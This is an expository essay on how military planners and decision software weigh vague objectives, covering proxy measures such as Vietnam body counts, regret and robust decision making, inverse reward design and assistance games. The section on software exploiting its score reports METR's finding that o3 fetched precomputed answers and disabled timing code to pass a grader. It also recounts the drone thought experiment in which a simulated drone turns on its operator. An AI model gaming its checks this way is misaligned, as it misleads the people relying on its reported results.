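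In a 2016 article in *Army Chemical Review*, Captain Jonathan Schropfer gives an example in which staff rank two plans on four criteria, weight the ranks and add them up, with the lower total winning. Plan A is better on the top criterion and plan B on the other three. With weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the plans tie at 18, and the staff choose A because it leads on the top criterion. With a top weight of 5 instead of 6, B wins by 16 to 17. Schropfer concludes that the largest weight should be smaller than the sum of the others, so that one criterion cannot settle the matter alone. This rule is a sensible guard against carelessness, but it would misstate the view of a commander who cares about one thing more than everything else combined.

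Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, advises planners to compare plans by how far they reduce two to four measurable risks, and leaves the degree of weighting "completely at the planner's discretion". He would leave out things nobody can quantify, such as public sentiment, because he argues that combat affects them only indirectly. This may do little harm in planning an attack on a defended hill. At the harbour, it would probably exclude the durability of the ceasefire, in effect giving it a weight of zero. The weights for relief and safety would stay in a ratio of 4 to 3. The escorts, which do the most damage to the ceasefire, would then rank first with 0.69, against 0.63 for clearance and 0.47 for negotiation.

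Weights can also be calculated without asking officers for them. *Strategic modeling innovations*, by Kiratsoudis and Tsiantos, proposes entropy-based analysis for choosing military plans. In its standard form, entropy weighting calculates the weights from the plans' scores, giving more weight to attributes on which the plans differ more. Applied to the harbour table, the standard formula produces weights of about 0.43 for relief, 0.17 for safety and 0.39 for the ceasefire, and ranks negotiation first. Safety gets the least weight because the three plans have fairly similar safety scores. The method is consistent, but its weights don't describe anyone's preferences.

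Designs for fully automated planning can hide the same choice. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes software that compares plans by "comprehensively" considering their probability of success, likely damage and reliability. But in its account of the final design, the program selects the plan most likely to succeed. Taken literally, that rule considers damage only to break a tie.

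### What the Americans counted in Vietnam

Weights help only if the scores track the aim. A proxy measure is something countable that stands in for an aim nobody can measure directly. The harbour table contains one, since the governments want people fed and treated but the staff are counting tonnes. A planner trying to raise that score would load bottled water ahead of insulin because water is heavier.

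The best-known military proxy measures come from the Vietnam War. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes an American effort built around two policies, attrition and pacification, each with reporting systems to measure progress. Attrition meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Pacification meant bringing the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's protection and control.

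The Americans launched the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967 to measure pacification. Every month, each district adviser graded every hamlet in his district from A to E on 18 indicators of security and development, and a computer in Saigon compiled the results. The Army soon commissioned an outside check. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, visited 40 district teams and sent Vietnamese students to interview villagers, then compared the advisers' grades with the judgements of other observers. They found the security grades reasonably reliable for following trends, and the development grades less clearly so. Grades for single hamlets were less reliable than totals for a district. Advisers who knew some Vietnamese gave more reliable grades.

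Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers were inflating their grades, but they saw how it could happen. They recommended judging advisers on candour instead of progress and never pressing them to justify a change. They also cautioned that they had tested reliability and not validity, since two observers can agree about a hamlet and both be wrong. At the end of 1967 the system placed about two-thirds of the population in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later the Tet offensive struck more than 100 towns and cities.

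The grades also affected the fighting. A later version of the system combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score and rounded it to a whole number, and planners used the rounded scores when deciding where to bomb. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets whose scores fell just above or below a rounding threshold. These hamlets were nearly identical, but those rounded down were bombed more heavily. The bombing increased communist activity there, which made their scores worse.

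Other researchers have found the data informative. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled, as theories of civil war had predicted. Careless or invented grades would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The system was highly controversial even at the time, according to Feichtinger (2022) in *Computing Counterinsurgency*. Yet Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America’s Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, wanted commanders in Afghanistan to adopt something similar, arguing that their measures focused too much on enemy activity.

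The body count, the main measure of attrition in Vietnam, has few defenders. Commanders reported how many enemy soldiers their units had killed, and a high figure helped an officer's career. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta but only 748 captured weapons. An Army inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, 61 per cent said the count was often inflated.

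Both measures were crude, but the body count had two faults that the hamlet grades largely lacked. Units counted their own kills, and a dead civilian could raise the total. Before using a proxy, a staff can check for both faults by asking who reports the number, what that person gains from it, and whether an outcome everyone would regret could raise it.

### Targets struck in 2026

General Caine gave the figure of more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours to convey how overwhelming the opening attack had been. By comparison, the coalition hit over 150 targets on the first day of the 1991 war against Iraq.

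There is a reasonable defence of using the number of targets hit in a day as a measure. Each strike on a launcher or warship brings the published objectives for Iran's missiles and navy closer. Air Force doctrine also favours striking many parts of an enemy's system at once, so that the enemy has no time to adapt. On that theory, the daily count measures the pace that is supposed to cause shock.

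Both arguments weaken as a war goes on. Schmitt argued in Just Security in August that the early targets were tied to identifiable effects, but that the emphasis later moved to wearing down Iranian forces in general. He wrote that the quantity of destruction would not be the measure of success. In the Strait of Hormuz, for example, the existence of a threat keeps shipowners away about as much as its size does, so destroying most of the launchers may bring back few of the ships. The number of merchant ships passing through would be a better measure of progress toward reopening the strait, though it depends on insurers and diplomats as well as on bombing.

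The count also gives a radar and a parked lorry equal weight. Software that speeds up targeting, as Maven does, can raise the count without bringing any objective closer. A headquarters that judged its new tools by targets per day would consider them successful regardless of how the war was going.

### Effects-based operations and General Mattis

Air planners had recognised this problem long before 2026. In effects-based operations, planners start from the objective, work out what change in the enemy's behaviour or condition would achieve it, and only then choose targets and weapons. David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, argued that the force only needed to stop Iraq's hardened air-defence centres from operating. This took fewer bombs than destroying them and left more for other targets.

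In the following decade, US Joint Forces Command extended the idea from air defences to whole societies. Its analysts mapped an adversary's political, economic and social life as a network and tried to predict how the effects of an action in one place would spread through the rest. In August 2008 its commander, General James Mattis, ordered his staff to stop using and promoting the concept. He objected that it assumed an unachievable level of predictability, required unattainable knowledge of the enemy, and encouraged headquarters to micromanage. He accepted that some of its techniques worked against closed systems such as power grids.

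Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, agreed with Mattis and thought nothing in the concept was worth saving. Its defenders, many of them from the Air Force, replied that the method had worked in combat and that Mattis was condemning a version that had been expanded too far. The core idea survived in the 2025 Air Force doctrine that Schmitt cites, which still calls for a clear link from objective to effect to target to means.

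The two sides were largely arguing about different terms in the formula for ranking plans. Deptula argued that planners should give credit for results rather than destruction, which concerns U. Mattis mainly objected that nobody can forecast a society's reactions well enough to calculate such results several steps ahead, which concerns P. These views are compatible, and a staff that accepts both would score plans on effects but distrust any forecast that depends on a long chain of human reactions. At the harbour, the staff could predict fairly well how clearance will affect the number of usable berths. Its effect on the parties' trust in each other is closer to a guess, and the staff should mark the score of 0.6 as uncertain.

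### Software that exploits its score

Colleagues and conscience can discourage an officer from gaming a measure, but a program that searches for high scores may find a loophole simply because it scores well. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported several cases involving OpenAI's o3 model. One task was to make code run faster without changing its results. o3 searched the running program for the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated, and returned that instead of improving the code. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so the code appeared extremely fast. METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it said no every time.

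This was a programming test, so it doesn't show that a military planning system would do the same. But the model failed even though it could state what the user wanted, because the score rewarded something else. A better description of the commander's intent will not help a planning system much if the number it maximises stays the same.

A more famous military example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade some strikes, the drone killed him. When killing him lost it points, it instead destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it. Newspapers reported this as a test. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, and that the story was a "thought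 experiment". The story illustrates a badly chosen score quite well, but it is not evidence of how any real system behaves.

The harbour staff can check for such loopholes before they trust a ranking by having the software find the highest-scoring plan it can, with no other instructions. They then read the plan to see why it scores well. If it lands 10,000 tonnes of bottled water, tonnage was the wrong measure. If it scores well by sending every ship past the town's only fishing ground, the staff have found an attribute that nobody listed.

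## Planning while the objective is uncertain

The harbour governments could take weeks to agree on a set of weights. In the meantime, the staff can run the analysis under several interpretations of the objective and look for a plan that does tolerably well under all of them.

Suppose the governments' words allow three readings, each with its own weights for relief, safety and the ceasefire. Applying those weights to the scores the staff have already given the three plans produces these totals:

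| Reading | Weights (relief, safety, ceasefire) | Escort now | Clear first | Negotiated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief first | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Ceasefire first | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Every reading puts a different plan first, even though all three use the same forecasts.

### Listing the undominated options

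The staff can begin by removing only the plans that nobody could prefer. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A program compares the plans in pairs, deletes any that another plan dominates, and shows the commander the rest with their scores side by side. If sending convoys in without escorts scored 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, the escort plan would dominate it. None of the three main plans dominates another, because each leads on one attribute.

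This method works without weights but depends on the staff listing the right attributes. For example, some shipowners may refuse to sail beside warships. If the staff didn't list shipowners' consent as an attribute, the program would delete the unescorted convoy because it was no better on any listed attribute.

More often, the method leaves too many plans. If a program generated 1,000 plans with random, unrelated scores, on average about 29 would be undominated on three attributes and about 270 on six, and 270 is more than any commander will read. Lempert, in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, a chapter from the American research organisation RAND, describes a planning tool that made choosing easier by tracing the trade-off between any two objectives while setting limits on the others. With such a curve, the harbour commander could see how many tonnes of relief each improvement in safety would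 require giving up, and pick a point without assigning weights to the objectives.

### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is how much worse a plan scores under a given reading than the best plan for that reading:

regret(*a*, *r*) = V*ᵣ*(best plan for *r*) − V*ᵣ*(*a*)

Here V*ᵣ* is the total score under reading *r*. The staff calculate each plan's regret under every reading and choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

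| Plan | Relief first | Balanced | Ceasefire first | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort now | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Clear first | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Negotiated passage | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |

This rule, known as minimax regret, selects clearance. It suits a commander who expects each government to judge her afterwards by its own reading, since she would fall at most 0.12 short of the best option under any of them. She can also apply it without judging which reading is most likely.

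But the rule compares only the largest regret of each option, so one extreme reading can decide the result. If an officer adds a reading in which only the ceasefire matters, clearance has a regret of 0.30 under it and negotiation has none. Negotiation's largest regret stays at 0.18, so the rule now selects it. An officer who favours negotiation therefore has a reason to find someone who holds that view.

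Adding a plan can also change the choice between the existing plans, even if the new plan isn't chosen. Suppose someone proposes keeping the warships away and landing a little relief from small boats. This plan scores 0.1 for relief and 1 for both safety and the ceasefire. Its strong score under the ceasefire-first reading raises clearance's regret there to 0.20. Negotiation's largest regret is still 0.18, and the small-boat plan's is 0.22, so the rule now selects negotiation instead of clearance.

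### Averaging over the readings

The staff could instead assign each reading a probability *p*(*r*) and rank the plans by their expected score:

average(*a*) = Σ *p*(*r*) × V*ᵣ*(*a*), summed over all readings *r*

If the three readings are equally likely, the averages are 0.563 for the escorts, 0.607 for clearance and 0.613 for negotiation. Negotiation is therefore selected because it has the highest average, but its lead is less than 0.01. Clearance would overtake it if the probability of the ceasefire-first reading fell from 33 per cent to below about 29 per cent and the other two stayed equally likely.

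Because the scores are weighted sums, averaging them across the three readings gives the same result as scoring once with the averaged weights, 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37. As with the average of two governments' weights, nobody holds the view these weights represent.

It is also unclear what the probabilities mean. If the governments have decided but the staff haven't heard, the probability of a reading is a guess about whether the governments chose it. If nobody has decided, it might be a forecast of what the governments will eventually say or a measure of how much influence each government deserves, and these could be quite different numbers.

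Equal odds still depend on how someone has divided up the list of readings. Suppose two governments hold the relief-first reading for different reasons, and a careful officer enters it twice. With four entries at 25 per cent each, clearance scores highest, at 0.600, and negotiation lowest, at 0.585. Minimax regret avoids this problem because a duplicate reading doesn't change any plan's largest regret.

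### Putting the readings on one scale

Both calculations compare scores across readings, treating a loss of 0.10 under the relief-first reading as exactly as bad as a loss of 0.10 under the ceasefire-first reading. The losses are comparable because the harbour staff set every reading to score 0 when all three attributes are at their worst level and 1 when all three are at their best. This scale is a convention, and no observation could show that it is correct.

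Other conventions are just as easy to defend. The staff might rescale each reading so that its best plan scores 1 and its worst 0. This doesn't change how any reading ranks the plans, but the equal-odds averages become 0.33 for the escorts, 0.68 for clearance and 0.53 for negotiation, so averaging now selects clearance instead of negotiation. Alternatively, the government that puts the ceasefire first might insist that its stakes are twice as high as anyone else's. Doubling its scores raises clearance's largest regret to 0.24 and leaves negotiation's at 0.18, so minimax regret now selects negotiation instead of clearance.

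Listing the undominated plans avoids the problem, because it doesn't require comparing one reading with another. A staff that wants a single recommendation can at least try several scales and tell the commander if the answer changes.

### Robust decision making at RAND

Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Lempert recounts, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war while the British task force was still sailing south. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations provided "insight" rather than predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. In RDM, analysts use a model they don't trust as a forecast to find out where a plan would fail. They work in five steps:

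1. The people involved list their objectives, the actions open to them, the uncertainties, and the relationships that connect these, often in a computer model.
2. The computer evaluates each proposed plan in a large number of plausible futures.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it doesn't.
4. The analysts and decision-makers compare the trade-offs between plans under those conditions.
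5. They use what they have learned to design better plans, often ones that begin with a modest step and specify which warning signs should trigger a change. Then they test again.

Lempert calls this an "agree-on-decisions" approach. Participants start with plans and may agree on one without agreeing about the future. The approach suits coalitions, whose members often join for different reasons.

The futures usually differ in matters of fact, such as the number of mines, but the staff can vary the weights too. Across all possible combinations of the three harbour weights, negotiation ranks first in about 43 per cent, clearance in 30 per cent and the escorts in 27 per cent. These shares don't indicate which weighting the governments will choose. The third step is more useful because it shows that the escorts can rank first only if relief carries more than about 45 per cent of the weight, and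 that negotiation always ranks first if the ceasefire carries more than half.

The fifth step can help more than refining the choice between existing plans. Suppose the talks reveal that both parties would help clear a single lane. That plan might score 0.5 for relief and 0.75 each for safety and the ceasefire. Its largest regret would be 0.08 and its equal-odds average 0.65, so both rules would select it. In an early RDM study of climate policy, a combination of carbon taxes and technology subsidies likewise proved robust by more than one standard.

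Users of RDM still need a decision rule. Lempert writes that no single criterion of robustness is best in all circumstances and that different criteria can rank the same plans differently. RAND's analysts often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below a threshold. If the harbour staff accept a regret of up to 0.12, clearance passes under all three readings and the other plans pass under two each. If they accept only 0.05, clearance passes under one reading and the others still pass under two each. Someone has to choose the threshold, and Lempert recommends discussing the criterion in the first step.

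The military applications have mostly concerned what to buy. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), a RAND proof of concept, tested mixes of air-launched munitions against many thousands of plausible twenty-year series of campaigns. RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* describes a workshop on using RDM for investment decisions, where participants identified technical limitations. A purchasing office can spend months building a suitable model, whereas a harbour staff with nine days could only do a rough version on a spreadsheet, though that would be enough for the calculations above.

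### Hard constraints

Before ranking the plans, the program can remove any that break a hard constraint. Constraints are easy to explain and check, and governments can sometimes agree on what they would never accept even when they can't agree on weights.

If the commander sets a floor of 0.5 for safety, which means no more than 25 people hurt, the escort plan is ruled out because it has 30. Under the balanced and ceasefire-first readings, this doesn't change the choice, because another plan already scored higher. Under the relief-first reading, the best remaining plan is clearance, which scores 0.58, compared with 0.68 for escort. Under that reading's weights, the difference of 0.10 is equivalent to about 1,700 tonnes of relief.

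A floor implies that no amount of relief could justify crossing it. That may be right for a legal prohibition, but it is odd for a limit of 25 people hurt. Such a limit would rule out a plan that hurt 26 people and fed the whole town, but allow one that hurt 25 and fed hardly anyone. People often use a floor because it seems to save them from choosing weights, and then set it at a round number.

Several constraints together can exclude every plan. A floor of 0.6 on all three attributes would eliminate the escorts, clearance and negotiation. Limits on uncertain events also need a probability, because "no ship may be damaged", taken strictly, rules out any plan in which a ship sails. The staff can guard against these mistakes by removing each constraint in turn and reporting what changes. The commander will probably keep a legal limit no matter how much removing it would gain, but she may want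 to reconsider a limit set at a round number if removing it would gain 1,700 tonnes.

### Asking the commander

Sometimes the staff can find out which reading is right before choosing a plan, and they can estimate how much this would help. They would pick the best plan for the correct reading, which would score 0.68, 0.62 or 0.74 depending on the reading. If the three readings are equally likely, those scores average 0.680. Without asking, their best plan is negotiation, which averages 0.613, so finding out first raises the expected score by about 0.067.

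The staff can compare that figure with the loss from waiting. If each day of delay lowered the value of whichever plan followed by 0.01, it would be worth waiting up to six days for an answer that was sure to come. If there were only an even chance that the governments would reply, the limit would be about three days.

Some questions are worth much more than others. Asking "Does relief come first?" is worth 0.06, almost as much as learning the exact reading. If the answer is yes, the staff choose the escorts, and if it is no, they negotiate. "Do you want a balance?" is probably easier to send to a minister, but asking it is worth less than 0.01. After a no, the staff could do no better than negotiate, and after a yes, they would gain only 0.02 by switching to clearance.

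These calculations have the same weaknesses as averaging because they use the same odds and the same scale. They also assume that an answer already exists. If the governments still have to decide, a decision is likely to take longer than six days.

### Inferring an objective from choices and instructions

A program can also learn about an objective indirectly. In preference learning, it shows someone pairs of options and works out her weights from her choices. A common model assumes that she usually prefers the option that her own reading scores higher, and makes more mistakes when the two are close:

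P(prefers *a* to *b* | *r*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V*ᵣ*(*a*) − V*ᵣ*(*b*))))

The number β measures how reliable the commander's answers are. At zero, they are no better than a coin toss. Suppose that β is 10, the three readings start out equally likely, and she says she would rather negotiate than send escorts. The probability of that answer is 0.14 under the relief-first reading, 0.57 under the balanced one and 0.95 under the ceasefire-first one. Dividing each by their total gives the readings new probabilities of about 9, 34 and 57 per cent. One answer has made the relief-first reading much less likely, without the commander having to see any weights.

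Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to an objective that somebody has already written down. In their example, an engineer called Alice tells a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass. She tests it on lawns and dirt paths, so she never thinks to mention lava. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive straight through lava when it meets some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat what she wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in the light of where she tested it. Their central assumption is:

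P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β × E[*w*\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here *w*\* is the set of weights the designer really has in mind, *w̃* is the set she wrote, and *M̃* is the setting she wrote it for. The symbol ξ stands for what the machine does in that setting when it follows *w̃*, and φ(ξ) for how that behaviour scores on each attribute. The expression *w*\*ᵀφ(ξ) is then the familiar weighted sum. In words, a designer is more likely to write an objective if it leads to good results, by her real standards, in the cases she considered. Bayes' rule reverses the inference:

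P(*w*\* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) × P(*w*\*)

Suppose the harbour staff gave their software weights for relief and safety in a ratio of 4 to 3 and left out the ceasefire. For simplicity, assume the only other objective they might have written was the ceasefire-first one. The software would choose the escorts under the objective they wrote and negotiation under the other. If they wrote it for the real harbour, and β is again 10, people who put the ceasefire first would have left it out only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for people who put relief first. If the two priorities were equally likely at the start, the probability that the staff put the ceasefire first falls to about 5 per cent.

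Suppose the staff wrote the objective for an exercise in which the ceasefire was never at risk and one plan was both the fastest and the safest. An objective that included the ceasefire would have selected the same plan as one that left it out, so the omission is no evidence about what the staff want. The odds stay even, and a cautious program would avoid plans that might wreck the ceasefire, or would ask the staff.

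Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. Combined with cautious planning, it kept the robot off lava that the written objective did not penalise, and it did substantially better than taking the objective literally. Working out what would have happened under every other objective the designer might have written takes a lot of computation, so in practice the program approximates. The program also has to know what the designer tested. A headquarters that reuses last year's scoring rule seldom has this information, so it would help to file each rule with a note of the exercises behind it.

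### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. Fern and colleagues described the idea in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under different names. The two players try to maximise:

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ)]

At each step *t*, the situation is *s*ₜ, the human takes action *a*ₜᴴ and the machine takes action *a*ₜᴿ. R is the reward they both receive, and θ is the part of what determines the reward that the machine can't observe, here the right reading. The factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything uncertain, including θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ. Asking a question counts as an action, and the machine should ask when the expected improvement in its later choices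 is greater than the loss from the delay, which is the calculation the harbour staff made above.

Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it, while the assistant has to work out the design from what the person does. A standard learning method failed, mostly because the assistant learned to do almost nothing. When it didn't know the design, any block it placed was likely to be wrong. They had more success when they trained the assistant to predict the goal and the person's next actions separately, and then to plan with those predictions.

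With a simulated partner, the resulting assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the partner's work from about 245 actions to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. A staff officer would value a planning tool that similarly removed the other night-time surveys from the schedule after the commander removed one.

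In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied games that repeat, with a person whose preference may differ from round to round. They proved that their efficient algorithms eventually reach about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best possible pair of strategies, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The algorithms learn slowly. Ignoring constants, cutting the average shortfall from that level to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the human and the machine share a code from the start. Resupply decisions might recur that often, but the force will open the harbour only once.

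The theorem also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what a machine can learn when preferences respond to earlier rounds. Kendrick argued that leaders work out what they want by looking at the options their staffs bring them. If so, their preferences would also respond to earlier rounds. The Minecraft game relies on a still stronger assumption, because the player can see the blueprint throughout, while nobody at the harbour has a blueprint.

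According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, whether to delegate to a machine whose values are only roughly right depends on how far its values differ from the user's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions it can take. Delegating every possible problem would require near-perfect agreement in values and complete trust in the machine's beliefs. This suggests dividing the work. The commander might let software with better tide and mine data schedule the convoys, while she decides whether to send them.

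### In the Moment

DARPA has run the largest public test of fitting military software to a person's own priorities. Its In the Moment programme concerns decisions on which experts disagree, starting with battlefield triage, where a medic decides whom to treat first. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) classes the programme among the narrow decision aids, which are easier to test than all-purpose ones. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system (Turek, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

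The researchers describe each medic by a few attributes, such as how strongly he favours saving the most lives. They present him with scenarios that have no agreed right answer and record his choices as a distribution, which shows his usual tendency and how much his choices vary. They then calculate an alignment score by comparing his distribution with that of a software aid. Finally, the medic sees decisions by several unnamed decision-makers and says how much he trusts each and whether he would delegate to it.

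Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one of the aids. A language model, guided by a few worked examples, rates every option on each attribute, and simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the medic's profile rather than the one with the highest score. If the profile has a risk tolerance of 0.6, an option rated 0.6 beats one rated 0.9. That makes sense for copying a person's style, but it would be wrong for an attribute such as relief delivered, where more is better.

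Early results were mixed. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 32 medical staff in which alignment did not significantly predict trust. In a later study with clearer scenarios, alignment predicted trust for the attribute concerning the number of lives saved, but results for patients' future quality of life were weak or inconsistent. When the researchers rescored the same data using patterns from a larger group of people, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. Trying a second scoring method after a disappointing first one makes a chance finding more likely, so that result needed to be tested on new data.

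McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, supply some. They tested 64 military medical personnel on four attributes:

- whether a patient was to blame for the situation;
- whether he belonged to the medic's own unit;
- how much the medic put his own safety first;
- whether he went looking for more casualties or stayed with those he had.

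Aids fitted to these attributes matched their targets better than an unfitted baseline. When participants had to choose between the two, they delegated to the fitted aid 85 per cent of the time. Alignment also predicted how much they trusted an aid, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in their trust ratings.

The 85 per cent matches the target that Kitware reports for the programme's second phase, up from 60 per cent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be a much stronger result, because someone who has to pick one of two aids may prefer the fitted one without wanting either to make the decision. The second phase, which began in April 2025, has moved from triage to cybersecurity. In 2023 the plan was to go on to mass-casualty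 triage, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023).

British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by the British defence laboratory Dstl, says the participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. The announcement gives no results.

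None of this measures whether the patients do better. An aid that copies a medic will also copy his biases. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a scenario with an injured thief and a less seriously injured person who had tried to stop him. The ordinary aid treated the thief first, while one set to value moral desert treated the other person first. A medic who made a wounded enemy soldier wait for the same reason would violate the First Geneva Convention, which lets only urgent medical reasons determine the order of treatment. Software that learns someone's priorities therefore needs hard constraints on what it learns.

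Fitting a decision aid to a person also takes many questions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would require 30 to 50 questions per person per scenario, and they found that about 12 per attribute were too few. A medic can answer that many in an afternoon of training. A headquarters could ask its commander as many, but it would learn how she tends to choose, and the unsettled trade-off at the harbour is for her governments to decide.

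### When the right reading is missing

Each of these methods works only if the staff have included the right reading among those they consider. Clearance's largest regret is 0.12 across the three readings on the list. But if the governments turn out to weight relief at 0.8 and the other attributes at 0.1 each, the escorts score 0.79 and clearance 0.54, so clearance's regret is 0.25. Trying every combination of weights, as in the RDM example, would cover that case. It doesn't help if the governments want to protect the port's fuel tanks, because no weighting of relief, safety and the ceasefire can express that aim.

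Methods that learn have the same limit. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes, like the original method, that the true objective is among those the program considers. Under Bayes' rule, a reading that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the commander says. The probabilities of the listed readings still add up to 100 per cent, so if the true reading is missing, the program may assign more and more probability to whichever wrong one best fits her answers. Even the Minecraft assistant's 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals were all arrangements of blocks. If a medic's choices depend on whether the patient is a child, an aid with no attribute for age will attribute them to some other factor.

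Lavaland offers a partial exception. In some tests, the designer had given the robot no way to label lava, but it avoided the lava anyway because it looked unlike anything in the setting she had designed for. Planning software could similarly flag a plan that takes the force into circumstances nobody considered when writing the objective. The staff can also watch for answers from the commander that would be unlikely under every reading on their list. Either would be a sign that the list may be incomplete, but the staff would still have to work out what is missing, and the missing aim may be one the governments have not formed yet.

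## What automated planners do with vague aims

Engineers and armed forces have tested planning software since the 1990s. Such tests could show whether a program detects that an aim is missing or undecided, but most started from a clear written aim, and graders mainly checked whether the plans would work. The exceptions are crisis simulations, in which researchers gave language models loosely stated national goals and observed what they did.

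### CADET and the commander's sketch

The US Army's Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), begun in 1996, worked out the details of an approach the commander had already chosen. The commander drew a sketch on a map and wrote a short statement, for example saying that one task force would attack along a certain route to finish destroying an enemy battalion. A planner entered this as 2 to 20 high-level activities. CADET split each activity into smaller tasks, assigned units to them, chose routes, and estimated enemy reactions, losses and fuel. The resulting plan could contain 500 actions and took about 20 seconds to produce on a laptop.

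*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a comparison between CADET, an automated planner, and human planners. The researchers chose five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, for which staffs had already written detailed plans, and ran CADET on the same sketches. A retired officer then changed 2 or 3 per cent of CADET's entries. To control for bias for or against computers, the researchers made a human-looking and a machine-looking version of every plan, adding spelling mistakes to the human-looking copies of CADET's plans. Nine officers, most on active duty, each graded four plans without knowing who or what had produced them.

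CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staffs' plans 4.4. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, not counting the time to enter the sketch, while a staff plan took roughly 16. The time saving is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that the plans were equally good, because 36 sets of grades with a typical scatter of 2 points are too few to rule out a real difference of a point in either direction.

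The judges graded whether each plan was correct, feasible and complete, and how it compared with ordinary Army work. They had the commander's sketch and statement, so a plan that ignored these would presumably have lost marks. Nobody asked whether the sketch itself served the operation's purpose. This omission was deliberate, because CADET had to follow the user's strategy. Kott and colleagues had rejected game-theoretic methods partly because these generate a strategy of their own.

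Even in this narrow job, the engineers had to decide what some vague instructions meant. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, give the example of a commander who wants two attacks to start at the same time. She might mean when the units set off, when they enter the area or when they first open fire. The engineers asked officers what they usually meant and built the answer into CADET as a default, so an operation to seize an area "starts" with the first movement inside it. Ground and colleagues expected officers from other armies to interpret such instructions differently, and wanted users to be able to change the defaults in the field.

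CADET also handled resource conflicts sensibly. If a plan needed more helicopters than the brigade had, the program marked the activity as questionable, finished the plan, and left the user to accept the problem or fix it. A planning tool could treat conflicting aims the same way, but CADET received only one commander's wishes and could not detect such a conflict.

### COA-GPT and a mission with map coordinates

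COA-GPT, the experimental Army tool that drafts several courses of action, handles the earlier step of devising an approach. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory tested it in 2024 in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They gave GPT-4 a mission and a description of the terrain and both sides' forces, with a map image in one variant. The mission was to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective at stated map coordinates. Since the mission already specified what the commander wanted, the model only had to work out how to achieve it.

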